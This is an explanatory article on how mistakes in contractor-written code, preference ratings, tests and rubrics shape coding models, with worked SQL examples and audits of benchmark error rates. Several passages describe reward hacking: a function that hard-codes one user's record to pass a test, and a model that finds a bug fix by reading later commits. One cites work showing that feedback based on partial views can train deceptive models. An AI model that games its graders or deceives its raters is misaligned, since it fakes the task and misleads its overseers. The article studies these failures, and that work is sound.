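# Errors in human-written coding data and what models learn from them

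## How human-written code and human ratings train a coding model

A coding model is a large language model that writes and edits computer programs. Developers train it first on vast amounts of internet text, including public source code, and then on a smaller set of material that people or other models produce for training. Paid programmers produce some of this material by writing example solutions for the model to imitate, and by comparing models' answers and recording which is better. Increasingly, they also write the tests and marking guides that software uses to score a model's attempts.

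These programmers make mistakes, and a model can learn some of them. How often this happens is hard to establish, because the leading AI companies do not publish error rates for the code and ratings they buy. How a programmer's mistake affects a model's behaviour is easier to trace. Training has several stages, and a mistake has a different effect in each.

### A small task and four ways to get it wrong

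Suppose a contractor has to write a Python function that takes a username and returns that user's record from a database, or `None` if no such user exists. A good solution is short.

```python
def find_user(db, username):
    return db.execute(
        "SELECT id, username, email FROM users WHERE username = ?",
        (username,),
    ).fetchone()
```

The text in quotation marks is a query in SQL, the language that most databases use. The question mark is a placeholder for the username, which the database receives separately and treats only as a value to match, whatever characters it contains.

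A bug is a fault that makes code do something other than what the task requires. If the contractor writes `LIKE ?` instead of `= ?`, the database searches for a pattern, in which an underscore stands for any single character. A search for `ann_lee` can then return the record of `annxlee`. Testing the function on `alice` won't reveal the bug, because that name has no underscore.

A vulnerability is a fault that an attacker can exploit, often in code that otherwise works. The usual one here is SQL injection, which comes from pasting the username straight into the query text. Most names produce the same result as before, but a visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` makes the condition true for every row. The function then returns the first user in the table, who may well be an administrator. A single fault can be both a vulnerability and a bug, and this line also crashes on the name O'Brien because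 the apostrophe ends the quoted text early.

Code smells are milder problems, signs of poor design that do not themselves make the code fail. The contractor might name the variables `x` and `x2` and copy the query into three branches of the function where one copy would do. Every lookup would still succeed, but someone who later changes the query could miss a copy.

A reward-pleasing shortcut is code that satisfies the rater or the tests without doing the task. If the only test looks up `alice`, a function that always returns Alice's record passes without touching the database. Shortcuts that appeal to a human rater are subtler. The code has tidy comments and an error handler that returns `None` on any error, so the rater never sees it crash. When the database is down, it reports that the user does not exist.

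These faults need different methods to detect them, which is one reason to distinguish them. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) built training data from programming problems. It used one procedure to rank solutions for correctness and another to pair vulnerable with non-vulnerable variants, which gave 3,145 pairs. For code smells, it used Pylint, a tool that inspects Python code without executing it, and obtained 3,392 pairs.

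### Pretraining and demonstrations

Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters over trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) so that it better predicts each token from the ones before it. Public code contains both the placeholder and the pasted username, and pretraining doesn't label either as better, so the pretrained model gives some probability to each.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the same kind of prediction on a much smaller set of demonstrations, that is, example answers for the model to imitate. For a task *x* and a demonstration made of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, training reduces the quantity

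loss = − Σ log p(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

which means that it makes every token of the demonstration more probable. The formula has no term for whether the code works. If the contractor pasted the username into the query, training raises the probability of that text just as it would have raised the probability of the placeholder.

Developers want the model to learn general principles from such examples rather than memorise them, as Semafor explained in an account of the coding-data business. A model that learns from `find_user` to build queries by pasting in text may do the same when someone asks it for code to look up an order history or reset a password.

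### Ratings and the reward model

Writing demonstrations is slow, and comparing two finished answers is quicker. A preference label records which of two or more answers a rater judged better. Developers use many such labels to train a reward model, which takes a task and an answer and returns a score *r*. In the standard formulation the scores of answers A and B imply a probability that a rater prefers A:

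P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

If the reward model scores answer A at 2 and answer B at 0, it predicts that raters will choose A about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the raters' choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the coding model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Training usually also includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

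A mistaken rating therefore enters training as a score rather than as text. Suppose raters compare the sound `find_user` with a version that pastes in the username but has neat comments, and they often prefer the second because of its comments. The reward model learns to give extra points for comments, even on tasks that no rater has seen.

Most companies keep their preference labels private, but the chip maker Nvidia has released a set produced by paid raters. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 40,000 comparisons, including 8,857 about code. The data company Scale AI supplied the raters for the code portion, all of whom had worked in software engineering. Three to five raters independently compared each pair of model-written answers, on a scale from one answer being "much better" to the other being "much better", and explained their choice in a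 sentence or two. They were also told to consider whether the code had enough comments and followed established style. These labels are therefore partly meant to capture a preference for well-presented code, and a reward model that learns this preference is working as designed. The problem arises when a rater misses a fault and prefers the faulty code because it is better presented.

Agreement between the code raters was high, at 0.897 on a measure where 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues credit part of that figure to filtering, because they had first dropped outlying ratings and the comparisons on which raters disagreed widely. High agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since three raters who all overlook the pasted username would agree completely.

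Preference data for code can be collected without raters. *Themis* (2026) assembled more than 350,000 preferences under five criteria for its reward models, drawing pairs from commits, the saved changes in public code repositories. The judgement in these pairs, and any error in it, comes from whoever made the change.

### Tests and rubrics as graders

Unlike most writing, code can be run by a computer, so developers can replace the reward model with a grader that executes tests. Much recent training works this way. Barber and Denain, who gathered comments from 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, describe the basic unit as a task plus an environment. The environment is the setting in which the model acts, such as a copy of a software project with the tools to edit and run it. The task consists of an instruction and a grader, which may be a set of tests or a language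 model that marks the attempt against a written list of criteria, called a rubric.

In one common method, GRPO, the model makes several attempts at the same task and the training procedure compares each score with the group's average. Suppose it makes eight attempts at `find_user` and three pass the tests. If a pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0, the average is 0.375, so each passing attempt is 0.625 above average and each failing one is 0.375 below. Training makes the passing attempts more probable and the failing ones less so. If one of the three passing attempts is the sound function, another pastes in the username, and the third returns Alice's record as a fixed value, training reinforces all three equally.

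A rubric can go wrong in a similar way. The criterion "handles errors without crashing" rewards the version that reports a missing user whenever the database is down. A test may also fail correct code, for instance if its writer assumed that capitalization doesn't matter but the task didn't specify this.

A flaw in a grader affects more training examples than a flaw in a demonstration, because a demonstration is one example among thousands, while a grader scores every attempt at its task. A model learns nothing from a task it always fails, so several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a minimum pass rate of around 2 or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. That many attempts give the model many chances to find a loophole. The interviewees consistently ranked robustness against reward hacking, the industry's term for getting a high score without really solving the task,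 above other qualities. One of their examples is a model that finds the fix for a bug by looking at later commits in the same project.

Graders also help determine which code a model learns to imitate. Barber and Denain report that developers use successful attempts from these environments as examples for supervised training. If the fixed-value `find_user` passes its test, it can become one of these examples, even though no contractor wrote it.

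### How the contractors' work has changed

OpenAI was buying code from contractors before ChatGPT existed. According to Semafor, OpenAI researchers met Jonathan Siddharth, chief executive of the staffing firm Turing, in early 2022 and asked for programmers to complete specific software tasks as training material for GPT-4. In *OpenAI has hired an army of contractors to make basic coding obsolete*, Albergotti and Matsakis (January 2023) reported that OpenAI had hired about 1,000 remote contractors in six months, in regions such as Latin America and Eastern Europe. About 40% were programmers producing data on software engineering, and the rest labelled images, audio and other material.

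One developer in South America told Albergotti and Matsakis about the company's five-hour unpaid coding test, which required him to write demonstrations. He had to explain in written English how he would approach a problem before solving it, and if he found a bug, he had to describe the fault and the correction instead of just fixing it. They added that such contractors typically had neither computer science degrees nor advanced coding knowledge.

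After Google managers learned that OpenAI had used Turing's coders for more than a year, they asked Siddharth whether 500, 800 or 1,000 programmers could improve their own model's coding, according to The Information's *The Startup Fueling OpenAI and Anthropic's Coding Race*. Semafor reported that within about three years of that first meeting, Turing's clients included nearly every major developer of such models.

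The jobs on offer in 2026 look different. Barber and Denain list Turing, Surge, Mercor and Handshake among the established suppliers of human-labelled data that now also sell environments. Surge AI's recruitment notice *Senior Software Engineer* offers $100 to $150 an hour or more to people who have shipped large production systems. The listed duties are designing tasks, writing tests and rubrics, reviewing model output and giving feedback, but not writing example answers. Mercor's *Software Engineer (Contract)* recruits engineers to build whole environments, including the grader, or "verifier".

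People still write model answers, though. In July 2026, OpenTrain AI's *Software Engineer for AI Training* (2026) advertised contract work building coding environments with "golden solutions", also called reference solutions, which are answers supplied with a task and treated as correct. Some of Barber and Denain's interviewees also saw growing demand for supervised fine-tuning, particularly from companies that trail the leaders and find large-scale reinforcement learning difficult to run. Human rating continues too. A December 2026 listing, AITraining.jobs' *Coding Expert, AI Trainer at Sovrano AI, up to $100/hr*, is for people to check coding agents' changes for missed edge cases and weak tests.

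Job notices show which skills companies are short of, but not how many solutions, ratings or tests anyone delivers. It seems likely that tests, rubrics and environments make up a growing share of coding contractors' work, and that more of the code a model imitates now comes from other models' successful attempts, though there are no public figures on the split.

Higher pay does not guarantee quality either. Barber and Denain report that a task typically costs $200 to $2,000, and one founder told them that finding experts is easier than managing them and checking their work. A researcher worried about contractors who pass the work to a language model.

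### What companies disclose

Contractors reveal little about their work because they are under heavy non-disclosure agreements, as Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) noted of those at Mercor. Companies' own filings add little. The European Union's AI Act required OpenAI to summarise the training data of its GPT-6 Astra model. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the text at more than 10 trillion tokens in total and confirms that the company and its vendors create data to improve the model, but it doesn't give the size of that portion, the share of code within it or an error rate. AIAL, an Irish research group, reviewed the summaries published under the same law in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) and found that they generally lacked sufficient detail.

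Anthropic acknowledged using data-labelling services and paid contractors for its Claude 4 models. In the *Anthropic Transparency Report*, reviewers at Stanford CRFM gave the company no credit for disclosing who supplied its human-made data, what instructions those people received or how large its datasets were. The report is part of an annual index of openness among AI developers. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because more than half of the indicators were new. Training data was among the most opaque subjects. Several of the index's 100 indicators cover human-made data, but none concerns how often that data is wrong.

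Researchers who want to measure errors in contractor-written code therefore have to study substitutes, such as open-source projects, the reference solutions that accompany public programming tests, or the few preference sets that companies release. For ratings, HelpSteer3-Preference is the closest substitute, since a commercial supplier's raters produced it, but they were judging answers from models that were popular in August 2024. These disclosures include no comparable release of demonstrations. Open-source developers write code to be used, often over years and with other people reporting the faults, whereas a contractor writes to a brief and hands the work to a reviewer.

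## What theory predicts about which errors a model keeps

Contractors' code is mostly private, but the training formulas are public, and they imply a good deal about which errors a model will learn. Much depends on whether errors are independent, meaning they differ from one programmer to the next, or shared, meaning many programmers make them in the same way. In the simplest theory, a model can drop independent errors, but it keeps a shared error that is common enough and may even make it more often than the programmers did.

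### Imitation copies the errors too

Suppose a thousand contractors each write `find_user` and 10% of them introduce a bug. Supervised fine-tuning favours a model that produces each version as often as the contractors did, rather than one that always produces the best version. If the model gives the bug a probability *m*, its average loss is −0.1 ln *m* − 0.9 ln(1 − *m*), which is smallest when *m* is 0.1. A model that produced the bug only 1% of the time would have a higher loss (0.47) than one that matched the contractors (0.33), so training penalises a model for making the error less often than they did.

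In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this. With unlimited data, a model trained to imitate a group of experts becomes their average, so it can't outperform the best of them. The proof assumes that each expert is equally likely to have answered any given question, and that the model's answers are sampled at the probabilities it learned.

### What the sampling temperature does

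Those probabilities can be changed when the model generates an answer, through a setting called the temperature, τ. At temperature 1 the model uses them as learned, and lower temperatures favour the likelier answers. If each complete solution counts as one choice, a solution with learned probability *p* is produced with probability

*p*^(1/τ) / Σ *p*^(1/τ)

where the sum runs over all the solutions. At temperature 0.5 this means squaring every probability and rescaling so that they add up to 1. At temperature 0 the model always gives the likeliest answer.

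Suppose 90% of writers are right and the rest make five different bugs, at 2% each. Squaring these shares gives 0.81 for the correct answer and 0.0004 for each bug, so after rescaling to sum to 1, errors fall from 10% to about 0.2%. But if 60% of writers paste the username into the query and 40% use a placeholder, the squares are 0.36 and 0.16, and the insecure version rises from 60% to 69%.

| What the writers produce | Errors at temperature 1 | At 0.5 | At 0 |
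|---|---|---|---|
| 90% correct, five different bugs at 2% each | 10% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 70% correct, 30% share one insecure pattern | 30% | 16% | 0% |
| 40% correct, 60% share one insecure pattern | 60% | 69% | 100% |
| 70% correct in four equally common forms, 30% share one insecure pattern | 30% | 42% | 100% |

As the last row shows, a model can keep a shared error that isn't in the majority. The error only has to be more common than any single correct answer, and there are usually many correct ways to write a program.

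Real models do a little better than that row suggests, because they apply the temperature to one token at a time. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proved that this isn't equivalent to sharpening the probabilities of whole answers. In a small example from *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), a per-token temperature of 0.5 left 31% of the probability on answers that began with an uncertain token, while squaring whole-answer probabilities left 21%. If the four correct forms of `find_user` differ only after the query, the split between the placeholder and the pasted username is still 70 to 30, as in the second row. If they differ before that point, the outcome depends on which beginning the model picks.

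### Chess players and invented facts

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained small language models on public records of human games, leaving out all players above a chosen rating. The training data did not include the rules or the players' ratings. At a temperature of 0.001, models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. As the theory predicts, the gain appeared only at low temperatures. It also came mostly from a few positions. The chance of winning rose by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players mostly play sensible moves and blunder in different places.

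A third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found that this group's moves varied less and suggest that this left fewer errors for a vote to correct. They also note that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions that no human expert could find.

The chess experiment didn't isolate a shared error comparable to a bad habit taught in a popular coding tutorial. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) controlled the errors directly. They invented a network of facts about fictional people and places, created simulated experts who each knew only some of them, and trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on what the experts wrote. When each of 100 experts knew 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at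 temperature 0. Only a small minority of experts gave the right answer to a question, but the others gave many different wrong ones. At temperature 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to the experts' own.

### Do programmers make the same mistakes?

It is a strong assumption that programmers make errors independently, and software engineers tested it long before language models existed. They hoped to make critical systems reliable by having several teams write the same program and using the majority output. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson reported on 27 programs that students at two universities had written separately from one specification for a simplified missile-defence system. The programs were individually very reliable, but more than one failed on the same test substantially more often than would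 be expected if their failures were independent.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million more. On 429 of these tests, at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the faulty programs contained the same geometrical mistake. The task required the smallest circle enclosing three points, but these programs computed the circle passing through all three, which can be far larger when the points lie nearly in a line.

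Voting still helped when Ron and colleagues formed every possible trio of programs and took each trio's majority answer. The average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and the worst case fell from 10,469 to 419. The remaining failures occurred on inputs where at least two programs in a trio failed. Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed, so an error that several programs share is not necessarily the most common answer.

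Knight and Leveson's students resemble contractors in some ways, since they worked separately from a written brief and had to pass an acceptance test. But they all wrote versions of one unusually geometrical program, so their results are weak evidence of how often contractors share mistakes. Contractors who use the same language model would probably share more mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, while the best single model scored 91%.

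### The same arithmetic for ratings

Reward models also follow the majority. The formula given earlier, which connects their scores to raters' choices, is known as the Bradley–Terry model. Rearranged, it gives the gap in scores that fits a given preference rate P:

*r*(A) − *r*(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

The gap is positive whenever more than half of the raters prefer A.

If raters randomly record the opposite of what they meant with probability *e*, a preference P becomes P(1 − *e*) + (1 − P)*e*, which simplifies to *e* + (1 − 2*e*)P. For example, if 90% of raters prefer the correct version of `find_user` and 20% of labels are flipped, the correct version is still preferred in 74% of labels. The score gap shrinks from 2.2 to 1.0 but keeps its sign. This holds for any *e* below one half, and at one half the labels carry no information.

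Random slips therefore increase the amount of data needed more than they reduce accuracy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a correction that divides by 1 − 2*e*, where *e* is the known flip rate, and puts most real rates between 5% and 20%. Even higher rates can be tolerable. In a simulation in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, and performance still followed the same trend as with clean labels, though less closely. The paper's theory predicts that with noisy labels, it takes more comparisons for the trend to appear.

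Unlike random slips, missed bugs bias the labels in one direction. Suppose raters compare sound code with a polished but buggy version. They catch the bug with probability *c* and then choose the sound code. If they miss it, they choose the buggy version with probability *q*, so it wins with probability (1 − *c*)*q*. With *q* at 0.7, the buggy code wins 42% of comparisons when raters catch 40% of bugs. When they catch only 20%, it wins 56%, and the reward model learns the wrong order. Raters can miss most bugs and still produce the right ranking, as long as *c* is above 1 − 1/(2*q*), or about 29% here. Measurements would be needed to tell whether real raters catch more than that.

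Below the tipping point, adding raters makes the labels worse. If five people independently judge each pair and the majority decides, the buggy code's share of wins rises from 56% to 61%. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind only makes the reward model more likely to learn the wrong order.

Reinforcement learning can then magnify a small preference. In the standard derivation, which *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) sets out, ideal training multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(gap/β), where the gap is A's reward minus B's and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If β = 0.1 and the model starts out equally likely to write either version, it ends up writing the buggy one about 4% of the time when raters catch 40% of bugs, and 92% of the time when they catch 20%. Real training stops well short of this ideal and reward models are imprecise,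 but whichever answer is ahead still gains, as it does at a low temperature.

Some more realistic descriptions of raters are also more reassuring. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulated raters who make more mistakes when two answers are close in quality. They always have at least an even chance of choosing the better answer, so the correct ranking is preserved. This assumes that nothing pulls them towards the worse answer. Polish pulls them that way when the fault is hard to see, and so does any arrangement in which they see only part of what a model did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proved that feedback based on such partial views can lead RLHF to produce models that behave deceptively or go to excessive lengths to justify their behaviour.

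### Training a strong model on a weak one's labels

These calculations assume the model starts with no knowledge. A real coding model has already been trained on a great deal of good code, and may be right where the person correcting it is wrong. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a small model in place of the fallible human. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those flawed labels. They then measured how much the larger model closed the performance gap between the small model and a large model trained on correct labels.

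On standard language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically closed about half the gap. On the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models, the task closest to contractors' ratings, students usually closed only about 10% of it.

The type of error mattered as much as the amount. Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with the same accuracy but different mistakes. The student became substantially more accurate than its labels when the mistakes were random, but it began copying the mistakes much sooner when they fell on the longest examples, a pattern that is easy to learn. In the most extreme test, the researchers wrote the weak model's answer into each question, and the share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to almost nothing. A tendency to favour well-commented code would also be easy to learn.

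Human errors may be easier to copy than the small model's errors in the main experiments. Larger students copied those errors less than smaller students did, perhaps because another model's mistakes are hard to predict. Burns and colleagues warned that future models may be much better at predicting human behaviour. Pasted-in SQL queries are common in public code, so a coding model needs few demonstrations to recognise the pattern.

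Later work explains part of this. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analysed simple linear models and showed that the student's error depends on the part of the supervisors' error that the student can represent. In one example, two sets of supervisors have the same average error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. They also showed that disagreements between supervisors don't reveal an error they all share. Similarly, comparing contractors with one another won't reveal what they all get wrong, and finding it requires some answers known to be correct. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that students gained more from supervisors whose mistakes differed from their own. They also found that leading models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved.

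The gap can be narrowed, at least on a small scale. Burns and colleagues recovered nearly 80% of it on language tasks by training the student to favour its own confident judgements. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic used human preference data from the HelpSteer collections. Two researchers spent a week tuning existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap, while a team of AI agents took five days to find a method that recovered 97%. That method also worked for judging whether code was correct. Another of the agents' methods failed on code because it relied on the student's own judgement, and the student was weak at code. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, performance improved by half a point, which is within the noise.

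### Rare tasks, memorisation and context

If only one contractor wrote code for an obscure file format, the training data has no correct versions to outweigh a bug in it. Even common tasks may have just one demonstration each, so the model has to combine evidence from similar tasks. Zhang and colleagues faced the same difficulty in chess, where almost every position after about the fifteenth move is new, and argued that their model coped by representing similar positions in similar ways. How well that carries over to code probably depends on the bug, because a habit such as pasting text into queries recurs across thousands of tasks, while a misread requirement may occur only once.

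Rare material also causes errors that no contractor made. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) considered arbitrary facts that can't be worked out from other facts, which in programming might include the name of a little-used configuration option. If a model's probabilities match the frequencies in its data, the rate at which it invents facts is close to the share of facts that appear exactly once in training, even if the training data contains no errors. The model would therefore still get some option names wrong after the demonstrations were cleaned. Mistakes about systematic matters like arithmetic have no such statistical cause.

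Memorisation also prevents correct examples from outweighing a rare error. If training repeats one faulty demonstration many times, the loss for that example is smallest when the model gives the faulty text a probability of 1, however few other writers make the mistake. A model can also fit a supervisor's errors without repetition. In the reward-model experiments with the largest gaps between student and supervisor, Burns and colleagues saw accuracy rise and then fall before the student had gone through the data once. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly concludes from theory that a strong model should avoid excessive training on weak labels.

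Overall error rates can also mislead, because a model's probabilities depend on the prompt. If 5% of all demonstrations are insecure but 60% of those that extend an old web application are, lowering the temperature makes the model's code more secure on most requests but less secure on requests to extend old web applications. Models also tend to continue buggy code in the prompt with more bugs.

Context can also help the developer. In a second experiment by Abreu and colleagues, each simulated expert knew only 10% or even 1% of the facts, but wrote mostly about subjects they knew. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect, because most of the experts writing about any given subject understood it. A company that gave its database tasks to security specialists would get some of this benefit even if most of its contractors had never heard of SQL injection.

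## Audits of human-written code: how often it is wrong

The calculations above assumed that 10% or 30% of programmers get a task wrong. Researchers have measured real error rates in the reference solutions to public sets of programming problems. People wrote these solutions in answer to short written requests, so they are the closest public equivalent of contractors' demonstrations. About one in ten of the Python solutions checked so far is faulty. The share is several times higher for database queries, which require knowledge of someone else's data.

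### Python solutions

HumanEval is a set of 164 hand-written Python problems that OpenAI released in 2021 to test coding models. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) wrote new solutions to these problems, ran the old and new versions on many automatically generated inputs, and compared the outputs. They found defects in 18 of the original solutions, or 11%. Ten had faulty logic and five failed on unusual inputs such as an empty list, so 15 solutions, or about 9%, could give a wrong result. The other three were very slow.

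One of the ten is a function that checks whether a date is valid. To reject days below 1 or above 30 in the shorter months, its author wrote the condition `month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30`. Python evaluates `and` before `or`, so the function rejects days above 30 in every month, including 31 December. Brackets around `day < 1 or day > 30` would fix it. None of the tests supplied with the problem exposed the mistake.

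A later audit suggests that 11% is too low. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) ran the same solutions against the stronger tests from Liu and colleagues' work, and 17 failed. That result adds little evidence, because the tests take their expected answers from Liu and colleagues' corrected solutions. But Farrag also had six AI models review the programs that passed. Of the 135 that at least one model rejected when asked to explain and fix any fault, 77 had a real defect.

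Farrag found defects in 79 of 424 programs that had passed the audit's tests. The 424 include Java translations of HumanEval problems and programs from two other collections, so this is not an error rate for HumanEval. Many of the defects were specific to Java, and 29 programs failed only at a numeric limit, for instance when an integer grew too large to store. Farrag mainly searched programs that a model had rejected, so the rest may contain more defects.

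### Problems written by crowdworkers

Researchers wrote HumanEval as a test for their own field. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) describes MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), a set of 974 problems written by crowdworkers at Google with a basic knowledge of Python. These workers resemble the contractors OpenAI hired in 2022, who typically had no computer science degree, more closely than HumanEval's writers do. For each problem, the worker supplied a statement, a solution and three tests, and could look things up online. The solutions average fewer than seven lines.

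Every MBPP solution passed its own three tests, but this is weak evidence that it is correct, because the same worker wrote both and would probably have built any misunderstanding of the problem into the tests. Farrag checked 91 of these solutions against the strongest tests available, which for 60 of them were the original three, and eight failed. Further inputs exposed three more faulty solutions. In one of these cases, the reference solution in an improved version of MBPP had the same fault. Either someone copied the error or two programmers made it independently, as happened among Knight and Leveson's students.

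The true error rate for MBPP is probably higher than these counts suggest. In *Pramana* (2026), a panel of related AI models flagged 42% of 60 MBPP solutions as faulty but only 5% of 40 HumanEval solutions. The paper attributes much of the gap to hidden defects that MBPP's tests don't reach. The samples were small, though, and a flag doesn't prove that the code is wrong. Of the 135 rejected programs Farrag checked, 23 had no defect that anyone could find and another 29 had requirements open to interpretation.

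Often the error is in the request or the tests, not the code. Austin and colleagues noticed ambiguous requests in MBPP, such as one to count the squares in a rectangle, and produced a corrected version of 426 problems. On 100 problems that appear in both versions, their model's score rose from 63% to 79% after the corrections. EvalPlus, which grew out of Liu and colleagues' work, later cut its own version of MBPP from 399 problems to 378 because some of the original tests were wrong. The developer of another tool, Eval-Arena, inspected the ten MBPP problems whose results looked most suspicious. According to a copy of the tool's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, seven were wrong, one because of its reference answer and six because their instructions were unclear or their examples contradicted the instructions.

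Such faults matter more now that contractors write tests and rubrics as well as solutions. They also persist in newer, harder benchmarks such as SWE-bench Pro, where OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

### Database queries

Some of the most thorough audits cover text-to-SQL benchmarks, in which a person reads a question about a database and writes the query that answers it. One such benchmark, BIRD, used a process much like a commercial supplier's, with double-blind annotation followed by expert review. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) still found errors in 263 of the 498 examples (53%) in an official subset. An AI agent tested each example by running its own queries on the database, and SQL experts then checked every problem it reported.

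That 53% includes examples in which the question was ambiguous and the code may have been a reasonable reading of it. A separate random sample of 100 BIRD examples is a better guide to the code itself. Jin and colleagues corrected 48 of them, including 41 of the queries, though they changed some queries because they had also rewritten the questions. With a sample this small, the 41% could be off by about ten percentage points either way. *MCI-SQL* (2026) describes another effort, which corrected 412 of the 1,534 examples in BIRD's development set, or 27%. In the largest group of these, only the query needed correcting.

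Many of the mistakes recur. BIRD's database of Californian schools has a column that distinguishes schools from districts, but its documentation labelled the column "unuseful", and Jin and colleagues list five questions about schools whose queries wrongly ignore it. In nine other questions, the query or the accompanying notes calculate a patient's age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year, which is wrong for anyone whose birthday is still to come that year. It is unclear whether one annotator or several made these mistakes, but either way the same error would appear many times in a model's training data. Repeated errors are harder to average out than scattered ones, as the previous section explained.

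BIRD's annotators wrote queries for databases they hadn't designed, on subjects they didn't always know. A contractor extending an unfamiliar software project is in a similar position. The contractor who writes `find_user` from a complete description has an easier job, for which HumanEval is probably the better comparison.

### Why the rates differ so much

Audits of the same data can find very different error rates. Spider, an older text-to-SQL benchmark written by Yale students, has a development set of 1,034 examples. *N-Best Hypotheses Reranking for Text-To-SQL Systems* (2022) reports wrong queries in seven of them, an error rate of at least 0.7%. In one, the question asks for airlines with at least 10 flights, but the query returns only those with more than 10. *GBV-SQL* (2025) counted 245 errors in the same set, or about 24% if each is in a different example.

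Part of this increase comes from *GBV-SQL*'s wider definition of an error, which includes faults in the data, such as stray spaces that make correct-looking queries fail. The rest presumably comes from closer inspection, which also raised the rate for the BIRD subset from 32% in an earlier expert review to 53%. Spider 2.0's developers corrected 45% of the examples in this successor to Spider in a first round of validation and 5% in a second. Jin and colleagues still found errors in 76 of the 121 examples whose answers are public. A low error rate reported by a supplier may therefore reflect limited checking.

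The definition matters even more for open-source code, where most large audits use static analysers, tools like Pylint that check code without running it. In *Clean Code, Better Models*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran SonarQube on about 450,000 Python functions from CodeSearchNet, a collection taken from public GitHub projects. It reported more than 200,000 code smells. About two thirds were names that broke Python's conventions, and about 34,000 were functions with overly complicated logic. Only a few hundred were of a kind that often signals a bug, such as comparing a value with itself. A function can have several smells, so the total doesn't show what share of the functions had any.

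Siddiq and colleagues had earlier found problems in 39% to 97% of the functions in three collections. Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Quality In, Quality Out*, explain that most of these problems came from Pylint's rules on indentation and line length. They automatically reformatted their own functions before checking them with a different analyser, Semgrep, which flagged about 5% of them.

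The 97% and 5% figures don't measure how often the code does what someone asked for. Of the 686 Semgrep rules that Improta and colleagues used, 582 concern security and only 37 concern correctness. Adding rules would help only to a limited extent, because an analyser usually has no information about what the code is for. The version of `find_user` that uses `LIKE ?` is valid, tidy and safe from injection, but nothing in it shows that the task required an exact match. The query for airlines with more than 10 flights has the same problem.

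False alarms inflate measured error rates. The experts agreed with 83% of the errors that the AI agent reported in the BIRD subset. Tests also raise false alarms. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that the tests for 35 of 122 problems from CodeContests, a set of programming-competition tasks, rejected solutions listed as correct. Some problems allow several right answers but have tests that accept only one, and some tests use inputs that the problem rules out. Farrag compared the disputed programs with their written requirements and confirmed 19 defects, but in eight cases the requirement left the answer open and in three the tests' expected output was wrong.

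### Why people make these errors

The audits give some evidence about causes, because the type of error often points to what its author didn't know. In both sets that Jin and colleagues examined, 58% of the faulty examples involved a misunderstanding of the database's contents or structure. Between 24% and 30% had an ambiguous question or an unclear output format, and 11% or 12% showed a lack of subject knowledge. Some annotators treated "K-12", the American term for all of school, as grades 1 to 12, which leaves out kindergarten. Others didn't know that a Formula 1 driver listed as "+1 Lap" has finished the race. (An example can fall into more than one group.)

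Evidence about working conditions comes mostly from the workers themselves. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report from the Communications Workers of America, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. More than half of those given an estimated time for each task felt that it was often too short for accurate work. Of all respondents, 87% said they were regularly given tasks they weren't adequately trained for. The median wage was $15 an hour, and only 30% of respondents were paid for time spent waiting for tasks.

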